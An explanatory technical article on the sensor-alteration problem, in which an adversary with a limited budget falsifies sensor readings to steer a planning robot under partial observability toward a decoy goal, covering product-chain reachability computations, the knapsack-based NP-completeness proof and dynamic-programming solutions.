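# Misleading a planning agent to a decoy goal by altering its sensor readings: how hard it is and how the attack is computed

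## What is the sensor-alteration problem?

The sensor-alteration problem arises in planning under uncertainty. An agent moves through a world whose true state it cannot see, and chooses its actions from sensor readings. An adversary wants the agent to end up at a decoy goal, a place the adversary has chosen, but can falsify only some of the readings. The problem is to work out which readings to falsify and what to report in their place. Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025) formulated the problem this way in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*.

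The motivating example is the defence of a base. An intruding ground robot starts in the bottom left cell of a grid and tries to reach a protected area in the top right cell. Six beacons in the grid each have their own colour, which the robot uses to navigate. It cannot navigate by counting its moves because a command to go north takes it north only with some probability below 1. The defenders know the rule by which the robot chooses its moves. Before it sets out, they change the colours of some beacons, once, so that the rule leads the robot to a guard tower in the middle cell. Spoofing a beacon takes energy and may endanger friendly vehicles that use the same beacons, so the defenders cannot change them all.

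Rahmani and colleagues consider a second use, in which the owner of a sensor network plays the attacker to find out how badly a saboteur could mislead the system. The mathematics is the same, but the two uses have different requirements. A defender who wants to trap an intruder can use any alteration that works most of the time. An owner who finds an alteration that works 40 per cent of the time knows only that a saboteur could succeed at least that often. Before calling the network safe, the owner needs to know the highest success rate any alteration could achieve, or a proven upper bound on it.

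### The world, the controller and the alteration

The world is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model with states, actions and chance transitions in which the agent receives readings and never the state itself. (The technical literature says "observation" for reading.) It has six parts, (S, A, P, s₀, Ω, O):

- S is a finite set of states, such as the cells of the grid.
- A is a finite set of actions, such as north, east, south and west.
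- P is the transition function. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and for every s and a these probabilities sum to 1.
- s₀ is the state in which every run starts.
- Ω is a finite set of readings, here the beacon colours.
- O is a function from S to Ω. O(s) is the reading that the sensors produce when the agent enters s.

Several states can share a reading, so a reading does not always reveal the state. Textbook definitions of a POMDP usually also include a reward that the agent tries to maximise. This definition has none, because the agent follows a precomputed decision rule and optimises nothing during the run.

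That rule is a finite-state controller, (N, n₀, γ, δ), where N is a finite set of memory nodes and n₀ is the starting node. The current node n and the incoming reading o determine the action, γ(n, o), and the next node, δ(n, o). A controller with a single node is a memoryless policy. Two nodes are enough for a robot that turns east at a red beacon, turns north at a blue one, and keeps its heading between beacons. One node represents "heading east" and the other "heading north".

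A sensor alteration is a function α from Ω to Ω. When the sensors should deliver o, the controller receives α(o). Suppose the world is in state s and the controller is in node n. The true reading is O(s), but the controller receives α(O(s)), so it takes the action γ(n, α(O(s))) and moves to node δ(n, α(O(s))). The world then moves to a new state with the probabilities given by P for that action. If an alteration makes the two-node robot read a red beacon as blue, the robot immediately turns north. Its controller is now in the wrong node, so the robot keeps heading north through every unmarked cell until it meets another beacon.

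α need not swap colours, although Rahmani and colleagues often describe it that way. It can give two beacons the same colour or remove a colour from the grid. But it must treat cells with the same true reading alike, so if the grid has two red beacons, α cannot turn only one of them blue. A real saboteur could tamper with just one, and the model can represent this if Ω contains two labels, "red 1" and "red 2", to which the controller responds in the same way.

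Each falsification has a price. The number c(o, o′) ≥ 0 is the cost of reporting o′ where o is true, and the cost of the whole alteration is the sum over all readings:

C(α) = Σ c(o, α(o)), for o in Ω.

Leaving a reading unchanged normally has a cost of 0. If every change costs 1, turning red into blue costs 1 and swapping red with blue costs 2. C(α) includes the cost of each altered reading only once, however often the robot later passes the beacon. The budget B is the upper limit on C(α).

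### The formal problem

Let D, a subset of S, be the decoy goal. The misleading probability Pr(α) is the probability that the agent ever enters D, starting from s₀ and n₀, when α is in force. Given the POMDP, the controller, the decoy goal, the cost function and a budget B ≥ 0, the task is to

maximise Pr(α) over all functions α from Ω to Ω, subject to C(α) ≤ B.

The word "ever" means there is no deadline. A robot that wanders into the guarded cell after ten thousand moves counts as much as one that drives straight there. The statement does not include the robot's own goal, which affects the problem only through the controller that somebody designed with that goal in mind.

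In a small made-up example, a robot starts in a white cell, and any action takes it to a red junction. There, "left" leads to the robot's goal with probability 0.9 and to a guarded cell with probability 0.1, and "right" reverses these probabilities. The goal is green, the guarded cell is black, and the robot stays in whichever of them it enters. Its controller has one node and chooses left at red and right at any other colour. With unaltered sensors, the robot ends up in the guarded cell with probability 0.1. To make it turn right, the adversary only has to report another colour at the junction. Suppose reporting white there uses 2 units of the adversary's budget, green 3 and black 4. With a budget of 2, the best alteration is α(red) = white, which raises the probability of ending up in the guarded cell to 0.9. With a budget of 1, the adversary cannot make the robot turn right, so the probability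 stays at 0.1.

The idea of steering a system through its sensors comes from supervisory control, a theory dating to Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in which a supervisor watches the events a system produces and disables some of the possible next events to keep it safe. In *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2020) worked out how an attacker can bring such a system into an unsafe state undetected by inserting false events into the sensor channel or deleting true ones. Related work from the same group added chance transitions and maximised the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The work of Rahmani and colleagues differs mainly in that the attacker commits to one fixed alteration in advance and the alteration's total cost is capped. They present the decoy goal as the difference, but mathematically a decoy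 and an unsafe state are both just targets.

### What the formulation assumes

The adversary knows the whole world model and the controller. This assumption excludes an attacker who has to learn how the robot behaves by watching it, or whose map is slightly wrong. Meira-Góes and colleagues make the same assumption. They concede that it may be hard to satisfy in practice, but defend it as the worst case, which is what security research usually studies. That defence is convincing for an audit, where the owner has both models, but weaker for the beacon scenario, because a base under attack will seldom have a copy of the intruder's program.

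The attack is offline, meaning that the adversary picks α before the run and cannot change it afterwards. This excludes online attacks, where the adversary chooses each false reading based on what has happened so far. For example, an offline attacker cannot report a beacon falsely on the robot's first visit and truthfully on its second.

In the formulation of Rahmani and colleagues, the robot's controller does not check whether a real route could produce the sequence of colours it receives, and the adversary faces no extra penalty for an impossible sequence. Meira-Góes and colleagues are stricter. In their model, the supervisor must receive only sequences of events that could occur in normal operation, because anything else sets off an intrusion detector. If a robot has such a detector and stops when it goes off, the misleading probability in the formulation of Rahmani and colleagues overstates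 what the same alteration would achieve against it. When computing the best alteration, Rahmani and colleagues do forbid any change to the reading at s₀, because the robot knows where it starts, but their formal statement of the problem does not include this restriction.

Each state gives one fixed reading, so the model cannot directly represent a beacon that the robot misses one time in ten. A standard construction handles such random readings by treating each pair of a state and a reading as a new state and moving the sensor's randomness into the transition probabilities. The resulting POMDP has fixed readings and up to |Ω| times as many states, where |Ω| is the number of readings.

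γ and δ are fixed, so the controller never replans. This excludes a robot that detects that it isn't making progress and computes a new route. It also excludes agents that track beliefs (a running probability for each state they might be in), unless a finite set of memory nodes can represent those beliefs.

Rahmani and colleagues also allow only alterations. Each true reading produces exactly one reported reading, so the adversary cannot insert or delete readings. But if Ω includes a blank reading for cells out of range of every beacon, the adversary can effectively hide the red beacon by changing red to blank.

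### Terms for how hard a problem is

A computer can always solve the sensor-alteration problem by trying every possible alteration. An alteration can change each of the |Ω| readings to any of the |Ω| readings, so there are |Ω| to the power |Ω| alterations. With six colours and a blank, there are 823,543, which a computer can easily try. With twenty readings, there are about 10²⁶, which is far too many. The important question is how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, which complexity theory provides terms to describe.

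P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed polynomial in the length of the input. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether a number is a perfect square, which a computer can do quickly because Newton's method approximates square roots efficiently.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, 89 is a certificate that 8,633 is composite, because a single division confirms that 8,633 = 89 × 97. NP does not mean "not polynomial", since every problem in P is also in NP, and compositeness turned out to be in P. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, which is still open. According to Cook, most complexity theorists believe the answer is no.

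A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. In the subset-sum problem, we are given some positive integers and a target, and must decide whether any of the integers add up to exactly the target. For 4, 7, 9 and 15 with target 20, the answer is yes, since 4 + 7 + 9 = 20. In the 0/1 knapsack problem, we are given items with weights and values, and must decide whether some selection weighs no more than a given capacity and is worth at least a given amount. To translate subset sum into knapsack, we turn each integer into an item whose weight and value both equal that integer, and set the capacity and the required worth to the target. Every selection then weighs as much as it is worth, so one that weighs at most 20 and is worth at least 20 must add up to exactly 20. The same reasoning holds for any target, so the two problems always have the same answer,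 and a fast program for knapsack can also solve subset sum quickly.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast general algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve every problem in NP quickly, so no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities, is NP-hard.

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also lies in NP, which contains only yes-or-no questions. The travelling salesman problem as just described asks for a tour, so it must be rephrased to qualify, for example as "Is there a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres?", with the tour as the certificate. Rahmani and colleagues rephrase the alteration problem in the same way for their hardness proof. They add a threshold r and ask whether some α within the budget has a misleading probability of at least r.

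NP-hardness concerns only the worst case and rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so an NP-hard problem could still have an algorithm that runs much faster than exponential time. Researchers used to rule out some of these faster algorithms by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, but this does not make NP-hard problems easy in general. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm does not improve on the best known methods for subset sum or the travelling salesman, which still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers and 2^n steps for n cities. Fortnow adds in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if P and NP differ, existing solvers may work well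 on the problems people care about.

When the best answer is out of reach, an algorithm may still guarantee a fraction of it. An algorithm for a maximisation problem has approximation factor 1/2 if its answer is always worth at least half the optimum. (Some authors write this factor as 2.) Suppose a knapsack has capacity 10, one item weighs 1 and is worth 2, and another weighs 10 and is worth 10. A greedy rule that takes the item with the best value per unit of weight first picks the small item, has no room left for the large one, and ends with a value of 2 instead of 10. Increasing the capacity and the large item's weight and value together makes this ratio arbitrarily small, so the greedy rule has no constant approximation factor. Taking the better of the greedy result and the single most valuable item that fits guarantees a factor of 1/2.

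A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, a haulier can deliver up to 20 tonnes and earns 10 per tonne, using trucks that carry 8 tonnes each and cost 50 to hire. If x is the number of tonnes delivered and y the number of trucks hired, the haulier must maximise 10x − 50y subject to x ≤ 8y and x ≤ 20, where y is a whole number. The best plan is to hire two trucks, for a profit of 60. A third truck would reduce the profit to 50, but if fractions of a truck were allowed, hiring 2.5 would earn 75. Dropping the whole-number condition leaves a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, whereas MILPs are NP-hard in general, although commercial solvers handle many large instances. In Rahmani and colleagues' program, the whole-number variables, each 0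 or 1, represent which reading replaces which, and the continuous variables represent the probabilities of reaching the decoy goal.

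## How likely is a given alteration to mislead the agent?

Once the adversary has chosen an alteration, only the world's transitions are random, because the controller follows its table and the alteration is a fixed map. The run is therefore a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. The misleading probability is the chance that this chain ever enters the decoy goal.

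Rahmani and colleagues build a product chain, whose states are all the pairs (s, n) of a world state and a memory node. Together, these determine what happens next. The world state alone is not enough, because in an unmarked cell the robot with two memory nodes goes east or north depending on the last beacon it passed. A 5 × 5 grid and a controller with two nodes give 50 pairs.

### Building the product chain

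In one step from a pair (s, n), the controller responds to the altered reading α(O(s)) with an action and a new node, and the world then moves. Since only the world's move is random, the probability of moving from one pair to another is

T((s, n), (s′, n′)) = P(s, a, s′) if n′ = δ(n, α(O(s))), where a = γ(n, α(O(s))),

and 0 for every other n′. The chain starts in (s₀, n₀). A pair belongs to the decoy goal if its world state lies in D, whatever its memory node.

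Suppose the two-node robot that reads a red beacon as blue moves in the commanded direction with probability 0.8, and to each of the two cells at right angles to it with probability 0.1. When the robot is in the red-beacon cell and the node "heading east", the chain moves to the northern neighbour with probability 0.8 and to the western and eastern neighbours with probability 0.1 each. The new node is "heading north" in all three cases. With truthful sensors, the robot would most likely have entered the eastern neighbour, still in the node "heading east".

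*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) times the memory update differently. Its controller picks an action from its memory alone, the world moves to a new state, and the controller then updates its memory with the reading from that state. This controller can behave like one from Rahmani and colleagues if it stores the latest reported reading along with the node, which multiplies the number of nodes by up to |Ω|. The misleading probability stays the same, but anyone who combines formulas from different papers has to check which state's reading each update uses.

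A programmer could estimate the misleading probability by simulating many runs instead of using the chain, but the error of the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. For a misleading probability of 0.72, 10,000 runs leave a standard error of about 0.0045, and one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many runs. Because of this slow convergence, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a product chain in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* to evaluate fixed controllers whose sensors have drifted from their specification. Simulated runs also have to stop somewhere, while the definition of the misleading probability sets no deadline, so a robot that has not reached the decoy when its run stops might still have done so later.

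### The equations for reaching the decoy

For each pair q, let z_q be the probability that the chain ever reaches the decoy goal from q. Then

z_q = 1 if q belongs to the decoy goal, and

z_q = Σ T(q, q′) z_q′ for every other q, where the sum runs over all pairs q′.

The sum holds because the chain must take one step, and its chance of reaching the decoy from the next pair does not depend on how it got there. The misleading probability Pr(α) is the value of z at the starting pair.

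In a made-up world, a robot starts in s₀, where the reading is o₀. The action E takes it to u with probability 0.8 and to v with probability 0.2. At u, where the reading is o₁, E leads to the robot's goal with probability 0.9 and to the decoy with probability 0.1, and N reverses these probabilities. At v, where the reading is o₂, N leads to the goal and E leads back to s₀. The robot stays at the goal or the decoy once it arrives. Its controller has one node and outputs E when the reading is o₀ or o₁, and N when it is o₂.

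With a single node, the pairs are just the world states. Let z be the value at s₀, and take z = 0 at the robot's goal for now. The four alterations of interest give these results:

| Alteration | Action at u | Action at v | Equation at s₀ | Misleading probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | E | N | z = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.08 |
| o₁ reported as o₂ | N | N | z = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.72 |
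| o₂ reported as o₁ | E | E | z = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2z | 0.10 |
| o₁ and o₂ swapped | N | E | z = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2z | 0.90 |

Under the swap, v sends the robot back to the start, so the unknown z appears on both sides of the equation z = 0.72 + 0.2z, which gives z = 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. The robot can pass through v any number of times before it reaches u, so there are infinitely many routes. Adding the probabilities of these routes gives the same answer, 0.72 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 0.9. Katoen's *Model Checking Meets Probability* makes the same comparison for a procedure by Knuth and Yao that simulates a die with a fair coin. The routes that end in a four add up to 1/8 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1/6, and a small set of linear equations also gives 1/6.

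Falsifying o₂ raises the misleading probability by only 0.02 on its own, but by 0.18 if the adversary is already falsifying o₁. The loop through v gives the robot another chance to reach u, which helps the adversary much more when u usually leads to the decoy. The adversary therefore cannot give each false reading a fixed score and add up the scores.

Giving the controller memory can change these probabilities. Suppose it has extra nodes that record whether it has received o₀ twice, and after the second time it reverses its rule, playing N on o₁ and E on o₂. With truthful sensors the robot never returns to s₀, so the misleading probability is still 0.08. Under the swap, a robot that has returned to s₀ has only a 0.08 chance of ending at the decoy, so the misleading probability falls from 0.90 to 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.736. But if the adversary changes only o₂, reporting it as o₁, the reversed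 rule plays N at u, and the misleading probability rises from 0.10 to 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.224. Under both alterations, s₀ has a different value of z on the first visit than on the second, so the equations need a variable for every pair.

### Why trapped states must be set to 0

The table uses z = 0 at the robot's goal, a value the equations don't determine. The robot stays at its goal forever, so the equation there is z_goal = z_goal, which any number satisfies. For the robot with truthful sensors, the equation is z = 0.08 + 0.92 z_goal. Setting z_goal = 1 would give z = 1, which would wrongly mean that the robot is certain to end up at the decoy.

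A trapped state is one from which the chain can no longer reach the decoy, such as the goal. Trapped states can also form loops. If two states lead only to each other, their equations are z₁ = z₂ and z₂ = z₁. Any shared value from 0 to 1 satisfies both equations, although the true probability of reaching the decoy is 0.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that setting every z to 1 always solves such equations. The true probabilities are the smallest solution. Rahmani and colleagues give only the two equations above and refer readers to a textbook, Baier and Katoen's *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), for how to solve them. A programmer who implements only those equations may get a wrong answer, especially inside an optimisation program, which searches for large values of z.

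The remedy is to find the trapped states, set their z to 0, and solve the equations for the rest. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) states the standard theorem that the remaining system has exactly one solution. To see why, suppose there were two solutions, and take a state where they differ most. The difference there is a weighted average of the differences at its successors, with a difference of 0 at decoy and trapped states. An average can equal the maximum only if every successor has the same maximal difference. Every state along a route to the decoy would then have this difference, including the decoy itself, which contradicts the difference of 0 there.

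Berthon and colleagues also state that a run of a finite chain almost surely ends in a group of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every member again and again. If the group contains a decoy state, the run reaches it. Otherwise, the whole group is trapped, so 1 − Pr(α) is the probability that the robot becomes trapped. A trapped robot may reach its own goal or circle forever, so a low misleading probability doesn't show that the robot will arrive. An owner auditing a sensor network can find the probability that it will by solving the same equations with the robot's goal in place of D.

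### Finding the trapped states

To find the trapped states, a program draws an arrow from q to q′ wherever T(q, q′) is positive and searches backwards from the decoy. It marks all decoy pairs, then every pair with an arrow into a marked pair, and continues until it can mark no more. The unmarked pairs are trapped. The program examines each arrow only once.

In the example with truthful sensors, the search marks the decoy, then u, which has an arrow to the decoy, and then s₀, which has an arrow to u. It doesn't mark the goal or v, whose only arrow leads to the goal. If the adversary reports o₂ as o₁, the robot plays E at v, so v now has an arrow to s₀. The search then marks v too, and only the goal is trapped.

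An alteration can also create trapped states. Suppose one cell lies directly west of another and moves never fail. The controller moves east from the western cell. The eastern cell has a blue beacon, and there the controller moves north to the decoy if it reads blue and west if it reads green. If the adversary reports blue as green, the robot moves back and forth between the two cells forever. Both cells are then trapped states, and their equations are z₁ = z₂ and z₂ = z₁.

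The search uses only the arrows, not the sizes of the probabilities. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) notes that the set of states that cannot reach the target stays the same as long as the arrows do. If the adversary's map gives a probability of 0.75 where the true value is 0.8, z will be somewhat wrong, but the trapped set will be right. An alteration replaces one action with another, which may have different arrows, so a program has to repeat the search for every alteration it evaluates.

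Adding one very unlikely transition can raise the probability of ever reaching the decoy from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot in the eastern cell slips north to the decoy with probability ε and otherwise goes back west. The equations are now z₁ = z₂ and z₂ = (1 − ε)z₁ + ε. Their only solution is 1 for any ε above 0, however small, while at ε = 0 the probability is 0. The probability jumps because the definition sets no time limit on reaching the decoy. The robot needs 1/ε round trips on average before it slips, so with ε at one in a million, its battery would run out first.

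For a robot with limited time, the relevant number is the probability of reaching the decoy within k moves. A program can compute it by setting z = 1 on the decoy and 0 everywhere else, then applying the equations k times. Under the swap in the example, this gives 0.72 after two moves, 0.864 after four and 0.8928 after six. The program doesn't need to search for trapped states, because their values start at 0 and stay there.

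### How much work it takes

Rahmani and colleagues show that the time to build the product chain is at most a constant times |S||N||A||Ω| + |S|²|N|². The backward search takes at most about |S|²|N|² steps, one for each possible arrow. The last step is to solve a system of linear equations with at most |S||N| unknowns. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves m equations in roughly m³ arithmetic operations. For the 50 pairs of the small grid, m³ is 125,000. A 45 × 45 grid with two nodes has 4,050 pairs, and m³ is about 66 billion, which an ordinary computer can still handle. Programs can usually solve the system much faster because each pair in a grid has only a few successors, so most entries in the system are 0.

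Each of these bounds is polynomial in the size of the input. A strict proof of polynomial time must also bound the length of the numbers, because careless elimination with exact fractions can make them very long. Bareiss's variant of elimination keeps their length polynomial.

Chatterjee and colleagues report that most tools avoid exact fractions and instead improve an approximate answer step by step. One such method, interval iteration, applies the equations repeatedly to two sets of values, one starting from 0 and the other from 1, so the true value always lies between them. In the swap example, six rounds narrow the range to between 0.8928 and 0.9008. The upper values converge to the true ones only if the program has already set the trapped states to 0. Otherwise, the goal would keep its initial value of 1.

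Rounding errors can still make such bounds wrong, so Chatterjee and colleagues designed certificates that a simple program can check with exact arithmetic. To certify an upper bound, a tool assigns each state a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the decoy. If every other state's number is at least the weighted average of its successors' numbers, then each number is an upper bound on the probability of reaching the decoy from that state. For the swap, 0.9 at s₀, u and v and 0 at the goal meet this condition. An owner who doubts the solver can use this certificate to confirm that the swap succeeds at most 90 per cent of the time, but it does not apply to other alterations.

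Reversing the inequality is not enough to certify a lower bound. If two states lead only to each other, giving both a value of 0.5 satisfies the reversed inequality, because each value equals the average of its successors' values, but the true probability of reaching the decoy is 0. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require evidence that every state with a positive value has a route to the decoy. For each such state, the tool provides an upper limit on the length of the shortest route, and the checker can verify these limits one state at a time.

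## Why does a limited budget make the best alteration hard to find?

A computer can quickly calculate how often a given alteration misleads the agent, but there are |Ω|^|Ω| alterations to choose from. The choice is difficult when the budget does not cover every false reading that would help. Each false reading is then like an item for a knapsack. It uses some of the budget, as an item uses capacity, and adds to the probability of misleading the agent, as an item adds value. Rahmani and colleagues use this resemblance to prove that the yes-or-no version of the problem, which asks whether some alteration α with C(α) ≤ B has Pr(α) ≥ r, is NP-complete.

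### Checking a proposed alteration

The yes-or-no version is in NP because the alteration itself, a table with |Ω| entries, can serve as the certificate. In polynomial time, a checker can add up the costs and compare the total with B, then compute Pr(α) from the product chain and compare it with r.

The argument requires the costs, the budget, the threshold and the transition probabilities to be rational numbers, each written as a numerator and a denominator. Rahmani and colleagues allow them to be any real numbers, but most real numbers have infinitely many digits and cannot serve as input to a computer. With rational inputs, a program can also compute Pr(α) exactly.

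An approximate value would not always be enough, because Pr(α) can equal r. If r is 0.25 and a solver establishes only that the misleading probability lies between 0.2499 and 0.2501, we can't tell whether it reaches r.

### Turning a knapsack into a sensor network

The second half of the proof is a reduction from 0/1 knapsack, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972 (*Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time*, 2025). A knapsack instance has n items with weights w₁, …, wₙ and values v₁, …, vₙ, a capacity W and a required total value L.

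Let V be the sum of all the values. The constructed world has a start state s₀, a state s_i for each item i, an extra state s♣, a safe state and a decoy state. Every state has its own reading, which is o₀ at s₀, o_i at s_i and o♣ at s♣. The agent has two actions, a and b:

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | to s_i with probability v_i/(2V), to s♣ with probability 1/2 | stays at s₀ |
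| s_i | to the safe state | to the decoy |
| s♣ | to the decoy | to the safe state |
| Safe state or decoy | stays | stays |

The controller chooses a when it reads o₀ or any o_i, and b when it reads o♣. With truthful sensors, the agent moves from s₀ to an item state or to s♣, takes the correct action there and ends up safe, so the misleading probability is 0.

Action b is correct at s♣ but wrong at s_i, and the adversary can exploit this. If the sensors report o_i as o♣, the controller chooses b at s_i and the agent goes to the decoy. This false reading has cost w_i and adds v_i/(2V) to the misleading probability. Rahmani and colleagues give every other change an infinite cost, so the adversary cannot alter o₀ or o♣ and can change o_i only to o♣. They set the budget B to W and the threshold r to L/(2V).

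A computer can write down this world quickly because it has n + 4 states and n + 4 readings, and its numbers are not much longer than those in the knapsack instance.

The published construction gives some changes an infinite cost, which contradicts Rahmani and colleagues' own definition of costs as finite numbers. A cost of B + 1 has the same effect, because one such change exceeds the budget B and no other change has a negative cost to offset it.

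The other detail is the controller's memory, which has three nodes in the published version: n₀, n₁ and n₂. The controller starts in n₀, moves to n₁ when it reads o₀, and chooses a at an item reading only if it is in n₁. For every other case, Rahmani and colleagues print two rules: one keeps the controller in its current node, and the other sends it to n₂. Both rules give the same misleading probability because they first differ just after the controller chooses its action at s_i or s♣, and that action takes the agent to a state it never leaves.

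The controller does not need this memory. The rule above (a at o₀ and o_i, b at o♣) works with a single node and gives the same probabilities. The problem is therefore NP-hard even for memoryless policies, a slightly stronger result that Rahmani and colleagues do not state.

### Why the two answers always agree

Suppose the knapsack instance has a solution, which is a set I of items that weighs at most W and is worth at least L. Let the adversary report o_i as o♣ for every i in I and leave all other readings unchanged. The cost is the total weight of I, which is at most W and so within the budget. The agent reaches the decoy exactly when its first move takes it to s_i for some i in I, so

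Pr(α) = Σ v_i/(2V), summed over I, which is at least L/(2V) = r.

For the converse, suppose that some alteration α within the budget has Pr(α) ≥ r. It cannot include a change that costs B + 1, so it can only report some of the o_i as o♣. Let I be the set of items whose readings it changes. The total weight of I equals C(α), which is at most W, so these items fit in the knapsack. The misleading probability is again the sum of v_i/(2V) over I. This sum is at least L/(2V), so the items in I are worth at least L.

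In the published version of the converse, Rahmani and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights instead of twice the sum of the values. Their conclusion still holds because the same wrong denominator appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. But the expression they print equals 100/15 in the example that follows, so it is not a probability.

### An example with five items

Rahmani and colleagues illustrate the reduction with five items of weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and values 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The capacity is 7. The values add up to 200, so each item state has a probability of its value divided by 400:

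| Reading changed to o♣ | Cost | Added misleading probability |
|---|---|---|
| o₁ | 1 | 0.05 |
| o₂ | 2 | 0.075 |
| o₃ | 3 | 0.10 |
| o₄ | 4 | 0.125 |
| o₅ | 5 | 0.15 |

Changing all five readings would cost 15 and give a misleading probability of 0.5. With a budget of 7, the best choice is to change o₁, o₂ and o₄, which costs exactly 7 and gives a probability of 100/400 = 0.25. The solver that Rahmani and colleagues ran on the instance found the same alteration.

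No selection does better. Each item's value is ten times its weight plus ten, so a selection is worth ten times its total weight plus ten for each item in it. Any four items weigh at least 10, so at most three fit, and the selection is worth at most 70 + 30 = 100. If the question is whether some selection reaches a required worth, the answer is therefore "yes" for 100 (r = 0.25) and "no" for 101 (r = 0.2525).

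An adversary who always picks the reading that adds the most probability per unit of cost would choose o₁, o₂ and o₃. These cost 6 units in total, leaving one unit of the budget unused, and give a misleading probability of 0.225. To do better, the adversary has to replace o₃ with o₄. With five readings, a computer can try all 32 selections, but the number of selections doubles with each additional reading.

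### What the proof establishes

Finding the best alteration is at least as hard as the yes-or-no version, because anyone who had the best alteration could compute its misleading probability and compare it with r. So no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best alteration in every instance unless P equals NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related result, that VP differs from VNP, which is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the algebraic problem as one that researchers had long considered a warm-up for P versus NP.

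The yes-or-no version is also not much easier than finding the best alteration, although Rahmani and colleagues do not discuss this. If a program could answer the yes-or-no question quickly, we could use it to find the highest misleading probability within the budget by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds. We could then determine the alteration one reading at a time. To test each possible report of a reading, we would raise the cost of that reading's other reports to B + 1 and ask whether the adversary can still reach that probability.

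NP-completeness also means that the owner of a sensor network may have no short proof that a saboteur could not succeed 40 per cent of the time, even though a single alteration can be enough to prove that one could. If a short proof existed in every such case, one would also exist for every "no" answer to every NP problem, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

In the constructed worlds, the run ends after two moves, the controller needs no memory, and every state has its own reading, so with truthful sensors the agent always knows where it is. The hardness therefore comes entirely from the budget, not from long runs or hidden states. If changing an item reading used none of the budget, the adversary would change all of them and reach 0.5. Whether the general problem is still hard when alterations use none of the budget needs a separate proof.

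A budget that allows only a few changes does not make the problem hard either. If every change costs at least 1 and the budget is 2, the adversary can alter at most two readings. With twenty readings, there are 68,590 ways to alter exactly two, and a computer can evaluate them all. For any fixed number of changes, the number of alterations is polynomial in |Ω|, but it grows quickly as the budget allows more changes. There are about 10¹⁸ ways to alter exactly ten of the twenty readings. The hard instances are therefore those in which the budget allows many changes but not all the useful ones.

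We cannot tell from NP-hardness alone how quickly the work must grow in those instances. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose basing such estimates on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture by Stearns and Hunt, instead of the refuted exponential time hypothesis. It states that deciding whether a logical formula of length ℓ can be true takes more than 2^(ℓ^(1−ε)) steps in the worst case, for every constant ε above 0. The algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis are too slow to refute this conjecture.

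Their method also gives a running-time estimate for sensor alteration, though neither they nor Rahmani and colleagues derive it. A textbook reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with k variables and m clauses into a subset-sum problem with 2(k + m) integers, which becomes an alteration problem with 2(k + m) + 4 readings. Because the number of readings grows only in proportion to the size of the formula, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, if true, implies that no algorithm solves every alteration problem in 2^(|Ω|^(1−ε)) steps times a polynomial in the input length. It would also rule out a running time of about 2^√|Ω|, for example. But the integers in this reduction have k + m digits each, so the estimate applies only if costs can be very long numbers.

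### When the costs are small numbers

Knapsack is much easier when the weights are small whole numbers. The standard method is dynamic programming, which solves a series of smaller problems and stores their answers in a table. For the five-item example, each entry below is the highest total value the adversary can obtain with the given readings and budget. Dividing an entry by 400 gives the misleading probability.

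| Readings available | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| o₁ and o₂ | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| o₁ to o₃ | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| o₁ to o₄ | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| o₁ to o₅ | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

The program fills in each row from the one above it. With a budget of 7, once o₄ becomes available, the adversary can either leave it alone and keep the 90 from the row above, or change it for 4 units. Changing it adds 50 to the 50 that the row above lists for the remaining budget of 3, for a total of 100.

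For five readings, the table is no quicker than trying all 32 selections. For 50 readings and a budget of 250, the table has about 12,500 entries, compared with about 10¹⁵ selections. But the number of columns grows with the budget, not with the number of digits needed to write it, so a budget of 10³⁰, which takes 31 digits to write, would need 10³⁰ columns.

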